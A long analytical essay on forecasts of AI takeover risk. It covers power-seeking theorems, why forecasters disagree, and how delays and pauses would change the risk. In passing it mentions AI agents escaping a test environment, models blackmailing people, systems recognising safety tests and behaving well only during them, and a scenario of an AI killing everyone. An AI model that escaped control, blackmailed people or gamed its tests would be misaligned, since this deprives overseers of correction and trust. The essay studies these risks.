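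### A theorem about staying switched on

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treats an agent's power in a situation as how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's present situation and R(s) is the reward it gets there. V\*(s) is the largest total reward it could collect from then on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones. E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, since power concerns only what it can bring about next.

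Turner and colleagues proved that, roughly, situations with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent can shut down or choose one of three other permanent outcomes, and the four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order. Shutting down is worth the most in six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent does better by staying on in three-quarters of cases.

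Thorstad's first objection is that an agent doesn't disempower anyone just by staying on. It might want to stay on so it can save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

He then changes the problem by adding "Dreamland", a place the agent can enter but never leave, where it can do many harmless things such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland adds 96 outcomes to the four above, and no two outcomes have the same value, the best outcome is in Dreamland in 96% of the possible orders. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there. Either that is true and developers have an easy way to make agents safe, or counting the possible orders is a bad way to predict what an agent will do.

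More fundamentally, training doesn't assign goals by shuffling them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more orderings in which some crime ranked first, but none of this makes him more likely to commit a crime.

This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue from how training works and how little anyone can see of its results. Thorstad's third claim may also overstate what a takeover requires. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees without seeking total control over them, because a large number of humans wanted land, food and timber. Many AIs that each took a moderate amount of power could have the same effect on people, though people, unlike chimpanzees, would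 see what was happening and could organize against it.

The incidents of 2026 fit Thorstad's distinction fairly well so far, since the models were trying to finish tasks, not to gain lasting control over people. If Thorstad is right that capable systems would mostly stop once they had a useful amount of power, then alignment is also easier than Carlsmith thinks, so the objection lowers the probability of Carlsmith's third premise as well as the two after it.

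### What mistaken dates say about correction

The superforecasters' dates for AGI now look too late. In May 2023 they gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070, but by late 2026 Scott Alexander gave it a 50% chance by 2034. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million, while the tournament's experts predicted $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already cost something like $60 million.

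These mistakes are a good reason to discount the superforecasters' timelines, but their low estimate of the risk doesn't depend much on those timelines. If they were certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise from 1% to 1.25%. After the tournament, its organizers asked 78 superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with about 0.2% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of nine to six.

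Whether people would stop a misaligned AI depends heavily on how armies, regulators and companies behave, which is closer to the political questions that earned superforecasters their reputation. Carlsmith suggests that good forecasters' biggest advantage may be in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to argue about. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, but he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view because they generally gave lower estimates than he did even after engaging with the arguments. Investors and academic economists also seemed less inclined than he was to expect explosive growth from AI.

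Their errors about AI progress still matter here. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics in its 2023 debate tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption makes late dates seem right and correction seem easy, since slow change gives defenders time to notice a problem and respond. Someone who drops the assumption after seeing the pace of 2026 should probably also raise the 5% for disempowerment, though the record on dates doesn't show by how much.

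Theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade the sceptics, but they said they would take real demonstrations seriously, such as evaluators finding AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The superforecasters gave their final forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. That escape should make them more worried about what misaligned systems will attempt, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could stop a system that was trying to stay in power.

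## What divides the forecasters

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed mainly about what happens once misaligned systems start doing harm. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was lower than Carlsmith's, and Soares's was higher. Carlsmith and Soares gave numbers for the same three steps, so one can calculate how much each step contributes to their disagreement.

### Dividing up a 17-fold gap

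| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems arrive by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 10% |
| Alignment is hard enough to matter | 35% | 95% | 2.7 | 35% |
| Misaligned systems cause a catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 55% |
| Total | 4.55% | 77% | 17 | 100% |

The three ratios multiply to about 17. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each step's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 17. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%.

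In percentage points, however, the disagreement about arrival dates matters 13 times as much to Soares's total as to Carlsmith's, because Soares thinks APS systems are much more likely to be fatal. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for arrival and kept his others, his total would rise by 1.4 points, to about 6%. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's, his total would fall by 18 points, to 59%. But timing still matters least for both forecasters. Soares's total would fall to 28% if he adopted Carlsmith's figure for difficulty instead, or to 16% if he adopted Carlsmith's figure for catastrophe.

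The split between difficulty and catastrophe is less reliable, because Soares was thinking of AIs that could already defeat everyone. His definition therefore includes part of what Carlsmith leaves to the third step. Multiplying the probabilities for the last two steps avoids that problem and gives conditional risks of 7% for Carlsmith and 90% for Soares.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith suspected that he and Soares disagreed because Soares expected a single AI to become able to overpower everyone else soon after AI passed human level, even though the rest of the world would be improving its own AI. He asked how much more hopeful Soares would be if progress were slower, or if such dominance were harder to achieve. Soares thought it was pretty clear that an AI could achieve it by thinking alone. In his example, an AI designs microscopic machines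 that spread into everyone's bloodstream and kill everyone at once. It needs only an internet connection to earn money and hire people for the laboratory work. Soares expected the danger to appear suddenly, because an AI that got 90% of the way to a working design wouldn't have 90% of the power. Carlsmith replied that almost being able to build such machines might already let an AI do impressive things.

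The largest factor in their gap therefore depends partly on how fast progress is after AGI arrives. The arrival date may also matter more than its 10% share suggests, because Soares's two 95% figures apply to AGI that comes before 2070, and he said he would give much better odds if it came later. The calculation counts any effect of the date on those figures as disagreement about difficulty or catastrophe.

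### Carlsmith's other reviewers

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and a public table lists their probabilities. Dividing each reviewer's overall risk estimate by their probability that AGI arrives gives a rough estimate of the risk if it does arrive.

| Forecaster | APS systems by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Implied conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
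| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% |

David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems probably wouldn't arrive in time but would be quite dangerous if they did. The anonymous reviewer was nearly sure they would arrive in time and thought people would probably cope. If both became certain of arrival and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 20%, well above Carlsmith's, and the anonymous reviewer's would stay at about 2%. Carlsmith and Lifland gave the same chance of arrival, so the sixfold difference between their risk estimates comes entirely from what they expect to happen after APS systems arrive.

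The gap between any two reviewers can be split in the same way as the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. On average across every pair among ten of the twelve reviewers, with more weight on pairs that are further apart, timing accounts for a little under a quarter of the disagreement. This average excludes Thorstad and a second anonymous reviewer because their total risk estimates were so low that they would dominate the result. Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, and including him alone would cut timing's share to about 1%.

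The reviewers who gave low conditional risks did so for different reasons. Ben Garfinkel gave only a 15% chance that alignment is hard enough to matter, since he thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. The anonymous reviewer gave that premise 80% but gave only 10% to high-impact failures, expecting warning shots to let people correct problems early. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's numbers for both premises but expected people to stop the systems later. Evidence that alignment is hard would therefore raise Garfinkel's risk estimate much more than the anonymous reviewer's, which would barely change.

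Some reviewers also thought that timing and difficulty were connected. Wallace suspected that people couldn't build APS systems until they understood a lot about how an AI's goals work. If he is right, the need for that understanding would delay these systems, but having it would make them easier to align. A short timeline would be bad news in a second way, because it would suggest that people can build such systems without that understanding.

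These conditional risks are approximate because some reviewers didn't calculate their totals from the premises, and a total may include catastrophes that the premises leave out. Several reviewers found the definitions unclear, and the second anonymous reviewer may have misread one of the premises. The reviewers were also a small invited group, so the table can't show how common each view is among experts.

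Their answers are also several years old, and the estimates of when AGI will arrive are probably the most outdated. If everyone in the table were now certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 and kept the same conditional risk, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would shrink from a factor of about 190 to about 68. Most of the disagreement would remain, though some of these people may have changed their estimates of the conditional risk too.

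### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The reviewers mostly wrote separately, so some of their disagreement may have come from misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate between AI sceptics and worried experts partly tested that possibility. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

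Neither the sceptics nor the worried experts changed their minds much. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

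The organizers also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these had to have an answer by 2030. A good crux has to be uncertain and matter to the forecast. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and give an event a 20% chance. If it happened, she would raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if it didn't, lower it to 0.4%. At least half of each group had a question about as useful as this or better. Such a question was only 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

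Learning more about alignment and alignment research would change the worried experts' forecasts most. The sceptics would respond more to the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities, though people who forecast AGI's arrival spend a lot of time on both.

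Both groups would change their views depending on whether METR or a similar organization found by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the worried experts would relax somewhat if it didn't, because AI would have gone years without developing these abilities. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. This average doesn't show how far the sceptics should move if such an AI appears, because a positive finding might narrow the gap by more or less than a negative one.

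People in both groups also said they would learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The organizers thought this was probably because a change of mind would suggest that those peers had seen surprising new evidence, though it could also be conformity.

The worried experts were more willing to rely on arguments with several steps of logic. A reader commenting on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues thought their position required this, because a sceptic can say that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while a worried expert has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with strong forecasting records is a bad sign. This reader would have felt quite differently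 if the superforecasters had all moved up to 1% or 2%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report did reach a median of 1%, and for an earlier cut-off date, so that objection depends a good deal on which group of superforecasters one consults.

### How long after AGI

Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so disagreement about its arrival doesn't explain the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried experts' 20%. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried experts 40%, which narrowed the gap from about 170-fold to 1.3-fold.

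This favours timing, but the timing of AI's dominance rather than its arrival. The sceptics mostly expected powerful AI this century, but their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450. The organizers defined that as AI being at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. A forecast that stops in 2100 leaves out most of the period when the sceptics expect this to happen, so their low estimate for this century is compatible with AI taking over eventually. However, people might hand over that much power willingly, and some participants didn't think it would be bad for AI to have it.

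When risk is summed over possible arrival years, the conditional risk for each year depends partly on the delay between AGI and catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2040 and give it a 30% chance of eventually taking over. If one expects any takeover to come within ten years and the other expects it to take two centuries, the first puts the risk by 2100 at 30% and the second at roughly zero. They differ this much despite agreeing on the arrival date, and they could also agree completely on how hard alignment is.

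The longer horizon may not fully explain the narrower gap. For the 2100 question, existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The thousand-year question also counted AI halving the human population or pushing human well-being below 4 out of 10. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, almost 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. They must expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or much of the harm to fall short of existential catastrophe, or both.

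Neither question is directly about takeover. Neither definition covers an AI that seizes control permanently but leaves billions of people alive and reasonably content. The two groups' disagreement about takeover could be larger or smaller than their disagreement about severe harm.

### Whether fear moved with the dates

If AGI's arrival date has a large effect on the risk, AI researchers should have become more worried as they came to expect AGI sooner. The newest survey can't show whether this happened because it has no earlier round, but it does show short timelines alongside mixed expectations about AI's effects. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Two-thirds thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Almost as many found it at least somewhat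 plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and fewer than one in ten expected it to be extremely bad.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct comparison in May and June 2026. It asked a panel of AI experts to imagine that AI progress up to 2030 was either slow, leaving AI merely a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that matched or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts then gave the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

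| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts thought the risk this century would be five times as high if AI improved quickly. Many explained that society and governments would have less time to adapt. Some doubted that a catastrophe would get that large, because smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first. But Soares's conditional risk is 13 times Carlsmith's, so the pace of AI progress could matter a lot to each forecaster and still explain only part of why they disagree.

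The comparison also mixes the arrival date with the speed of progress, since in the rapid scenario AI goes from its 2026 abilities to beating the best humans in about four years. Most of the panel expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey a few weeks earlier, gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it comes this century. The catastrophes also include accidents and people misusing AI, so the fivefold difference may not apply to takeover.

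Surveys by the research group AI Impacts are better for following opinion over time, because they repeated almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

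According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, even though the expected arrival date of AGI had moved 14 years closer.

This is weaker evidence against timing than it looks, because the question told people to assume that such machines would exist at some point and set no cut-off date. Earlier arrival therefore couldn't raise the answer by putting more of the danger before a deadline. It could do so only if researchers thought earlier AI would be more dangerous, and they may never have made that connection. The institute's 2026 experts apparently did when they had to compare two scenarios directly. A median can also stay the same while many individual answers change, especially when people favor round numbers such as 5%.

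Small changes in wording affect forecasters' answers in ways that make little sense. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports how three random groups answered different versions of a question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% for future AI advances in general and 10% for humans being unable to control AI, which should be less likely because it is only one of the possible causes. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question left the median at 5%. If the median is the same with and without a deadline, the answers probably aren't precise enough to show the effect of AI arriving 14 years sooner.

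The forecast arrival dates are also unreliable. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, and got a 50% chance by 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for every task, though the two achievements should be nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential.

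Comparisons between groups support timing a little more. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than the rest and gave higher median risks of extinction or disempowerment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030 and three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But Epoch's forecasters had much in common with the AI safety community, and people often join that community because they already think AI is both close and dangerous.

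Researchers may also give similar answers year after year because few have studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Lack of exposure doesn't seem to make people less worried, though. Among researchers who told AI Impacts they had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone else. Many of them may have answered 5% only to say that the danger is real but unlikely.

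Researchers also estimated how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%. Researchers had hardly changed their estimates of this speed, even though they now expected human-level AI much sooner. If the danger depends more on that speed than on the arrival date, they had little reason to become more afraid of extremely bad outcomes.

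## How much extra time lowers the risk

The experts who compared slow and rapid AI progress thought slow progress was much safer, but they didn't say how much each extra year lowers the risk. That depends on how much work alignment still needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks it needs 2, 10 or 100 years of research, and gives each a probability of one third. If AGI comes in 3 years, researchers will have solved alignment only if it needed 2 years, so there is a two-thirds chance that it is unsolved. If AGI comes in 15 years, the chance is one third. If it comes in 50 years, the chance is still one third, because 15 years was already enough if alignment needs 2 or 10 years of research, and 50 is still too few if it needs 100.

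All the improvement comes from the ten-year case. Timing matters to this forecaster only to the extent that she believes in intermediate difficulty, as two people with different beliefs show:

| Belief in 2, 10 and 100 years | Unsolved if AGI comes in 3 years | In 15 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 55% | 45% | 45% |

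What counts as intermediate depends on the dates. If AGI were a year away, a short delay could rescue the two-year case, and a civilization that could wait 150 years would solve all three. With N years needed and A available, as before, the gain from one more year is

P(N > A) − P(N > A + 1) = P(A < N ≤ A + 1)

An extra year raises the chance that researchers solve alignment in time by the probability that they would solve it during that year. If someone spreads a one-third probability evenly over the twelve years from year 3 to year 15, each of those years adds about 2.8 percentage points.

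Unsolved alignment doesn't always lead to takeover, so extra time lowers the risk of takeover by less than it lowers the chance that alignment is unsolved. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance of catastrophe once the first two steps of his three-step model had happened. With that figure, going from 3 years to 15 cuts the forecaster's estimate of takeover risk from 13% to 7%. With Soares's 95%, it cuts the estimate from 63% to 32%. Two people can therefore agree about how hard alignment is and when AGI will come, and still disagree widely about how much a delay would lower the risk.

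### Letting alignment and catastrophe race

A modeller with a background in health economics tested this interaction in an entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. The steps in Carlsmith's model have no dates, so the model can't account for someone solving alignment partway through and preventing the remaining steps.

The simulation keeps Carlsmith's steps but adds a length of time to each. The outcome depends on which comes first: an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. The simulation runs thousands of times, with dates picked at random from the answers to a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. It assumes that someone invents AGI by 2070.

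The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution a few years too late, because it would ignore the range of possible dates. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and a solution to alignment in 2045, 2060 or 2075. The median date for catastrophe is five years earlier, but alignment is solved first in three of the nine possible pairs of dates.

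With the order fixed, the simulation gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. When the order could vary, the risk fell by about a third, to 6.7%. Alignment doesn't account for the whole drop, because in some runs the AI catastrophe is avoided only because a different disaster happens first.

The modeller also found that moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, though the modeller had little confidence in that figure. It is far below the 2.8 points in the earlier example, partly because these respondents already thought catastrophe fairly unlikely. When the total risk is about 10%, half a century of delay can't lower it by more than 10 points.

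Only one respondent expected alignment to be solved before AGI, but about a fifth expected it to be solved before catastrophe. In these answers, the chance of solving alignment in time therefore comes mostly from the period between AGI and catastrophe. Some respondents gave no date for alignment, and the simulation assumes they think it is impossible. A delay can't help in runs that use their answers, just as it didn't help with the hundred-year problem.

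The simulation assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step, after which the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. Partial solutions might lower the risk much earlier. But a method that works on one generation of AI might fail on the next, in which case the danger would not end on a single date. In a variant, humanity was also safe if researchers found a reliable test for misalignment before people handed power to AI, because governments could then ban the systems that failed it. This lowered the risk considerably further, though the modeller thought someone who understood alignment better should redo the work.

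Alignment research may be limited more by money or skilled people than by time. If so, a few researchers might achieve less in a decade than many would in two years. The simulation also leaves out governments, which might respond to a growing danger by funding more research.

### Uncertainty that looks like safety

A separate team turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities or use those of his reviewers. Halving any of the six probabilities halves the result, so how much each one matters depends on how far it could plausibly change. The reviewers' answers about timelines were spread almost evenly across the whole range, while most agreed that losing control would be a catastrophe. A different timeline estimate can therefore change the total a lot, but only by changing the probability that the systems arrive before the cut-off.

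The model can also use a range for each probability instead of a single value. As the ranges widen, the median estimate of catastrophe drops from 5% to about 0.75%. If the premises are reframed so that survival needs six things to go right, the same uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. Both effects are misleading, because the average estimate barely moves, and the average is the right measure of how large the risk is. For example, someone who finds a 1% risk and a 19% risk equally plausible should estimate the risk at 10%.

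The race simulation avoids this problem because it holds the probability of each step fixed and varies only the dates. The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% therefore comes from the order of events.

The team explains the illusion with a standard formula for the average of a product:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when *x* and *y* tend to be high together. The team's model leaves it out, although timing and difficulty are probably related. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views. On the first, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by the cut-off and an 80% chance of arriving before alignment is ready. On the second, the figures are 50% and 20%. Multiplying the averages, 70% and 50%, treats the inputs as unrelated and gives 35%. Multiplying within each view and then averaging gives 41%. The extra six points come from worlds where AGI arrives early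 and before alignment is ready.

The team also discusses whether survival needs many things to go right. They think that requiring a fixed list of conditions rules out "muddling through", in which humanity survives without a proper plan. Participants at a workshop on the model thought Carlsmith's version leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with an equally pessimistic one. The team suggests replacing the yes-or-no premise about difficulty with a range of difficulties, each with its own chance of success, as in the example of 2, 10 and 100 years.

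If humanity manages alignment by fixing problems as they arise, the date of the first AGI may matter less than the time between later generations of AI. Twenty extra years before the first AGI won't help much if the next ten generations all come within a year.

### Waiting before AGI and waiting with it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models how long to wait before launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who will die of other things if the wait is too long. In his simplest model, the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year:

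P(catastrophe if launched at time t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here *r* is the rate of progress in safety. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which correspond to yearly death rates of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is then

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

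or no wait at all if this comes out negative. For a starting risk of 50%, the formulas give:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after ten years | Best wait for people alive now | Risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 17% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | Almost zero | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best waiting time is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. A short wait is enough when safety improves quickly, and when it hardly improves, people age while the risk barely falls. In the top row, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, with an even chance of killing everyone. Someone mainly concerned with preventing catastrophe would keep waiting, because in this model waiting always lowers the risk. Bostrom leaves what timing is best for future generations to later work, and says his results don't by themselves support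 any particular policy.

Nobody knows how fast progress would lower the risk, so the second decade of a delay may help much less than the first. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and is equally likely to shrink by 1% every year or to halve every year. The first decade cuts the average risk to about 23%, but the second cuts it only to about 20%. After the first decade, the risk is almost gone in the fast case, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the slow one.

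Bostrom also expects safety research to progress unevenly. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, but before its developers release it widely, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall": a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after reaching AGI lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, he would speed up development before AGI to reach the productive period sooner.

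The strongest argument against delaying AGI itself is that if the most useful research needs a system that doesn't exist yet, delaying that system may mostly delay the research. Anthropic's work on blackmail, for instance, needed models capable of blackmailing someone. But the same work shows that researchers can learn a lot from systems well short of AGI. Bostrom also assumed his schedule of progress rather than measuring it.

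The distinction matters most if AI can do alignment research. In the example with three difficulties, suppose AGI arrives in 3 years and then does ten years' worth of alignment research every year. If its developers hold it at that level for one year, 13 years of work get done, which is enough to solve the ten-year problem. If they hold it there for ten years, 103 years of work get done, which is enough to solve the hundred-year problem too. If AGI instead arrived in year 50 and its developers didn't pause afterwards, only 50 years of work would get done, and the hundred-year problem would remain unsolved.

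The weak point is that people have to trust what the AGI produces and know when it is safe to continue. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers test the system repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 80% or 5%. After a single pass, they can be 83% confident in the lower figure. If the choice is between 20% and 10%, a pass raises their confidence in the lower figure only to 53%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but do little to distinguish a fairly dangerous one from a somewhat safer one. If a dangerous system can recognize the tests and behave well during them, passing is even weaker evidence of safety.

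### A decade at the level of human experts

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo explained the proposal, called Plan A, to Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The United States and China would ban rapid progress in which AI builds its own successors. AI would keep improving at a more ordinary pace until it surpassed top human experts in the mid-2030s, then stay at that level while researchers worked on alignment. If they hadn't solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

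Plan A slows progress near and after AGI much more than it delays the first useful systems. Even during the slowdown, economic output could double in a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs.

Kokotajlo is sure that three months isn't enough to solve alignment, and thinks a year probably isn't either. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design, and even short stops add up. Some failures may also stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if people did all the research themselves. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, working at the level of human researchers and thinking a hundred times as fast, could finish in a few years.

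He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if countries and companies keep racing. Under Plan A, he still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that about a decade of extra time lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points. That is about 3.5 points a year, compared with 0.1 points a year in the race simulation.

The comparison is rough, because "total catastrophe" may not mean the same as loss of control, and Plan A includes much more than extra time. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, independently trained AIs would monitor one another, and no single country or company could get far ahead. Some of the fall presumably comes from these measures. Some of the remaining 15% may be risk that no amount of time would remove, since the plan already lets the pause last as long as alignment needs. Plan A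 gives only a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

### Computing power that piles up

A delay can make the period after it more dangerous, because manufacturers may keep making chips while AI developers hold back. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to pause broke down, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and everything would go faster than if nobody had paused.

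Suppose that without a delay, AGI arrives in 3 years and superintelligence 2 years after that. If AGI does ten years' worth of alignment research a year, 23 years' worth will be done by the time superintelligence arrives. Now suppose a five-year delay moves AGI to year 8, but the computing power accumulated in the meantime shortens the gap before superintelligence to four months. The total falls to about 11 years' worth, because the delay adds five years of human research but removes almost 17 years' worth of research by AI. The loss would be smaller if developers also used the extra computing power for alignment, but a company in a race would be tempted to use it to get ahead.

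Kokotajlo wants the deal to be reversible. If it collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new data centres, either with a remote kill switch or by attacking them in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so that an attack wouldn't mean bombing a rival's territory. Destroying the centres would return both sides to roughly the computing power they had when they signed. But governments would have to put some of their most valuable property where an adversary could destroy it, which helps explain why the plan's own proponents give it low odds. A simpler measure would be to limit the share of their computing power that companies can use for research rather than for serving customers. Kokotajlo suggests 20%.

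### Rivals who don't wait

A developer that pauses alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts any current lead at a few months. In the example, three months with an AGI that does ten years' worth of research a year would yield two and a half years' worth. That could be enough to solve the two-year problem but would do little for the others. Still, Bostrom expects research to go fastest during this period, so those three months may be more useful than three months at any other time.

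A longer pause needs government action, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. A ban with an exception for national security could move the work into military programmes, where fewer people could check it. A ban in only some countries could leave development to the least cooperative ones. An international ban strict enough to prevent that might become permanent, or might need an enforcement system so powerful that it would itself be dangerous.

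Kokotajlo argues that cheating on a pause would be hard. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and he doesn't think a secret project with smuggled chips could keep up with the open ones. He proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. If he's right, the usual objection that a pause hands the lead to China is weaker than it sounds, at least for a few years.

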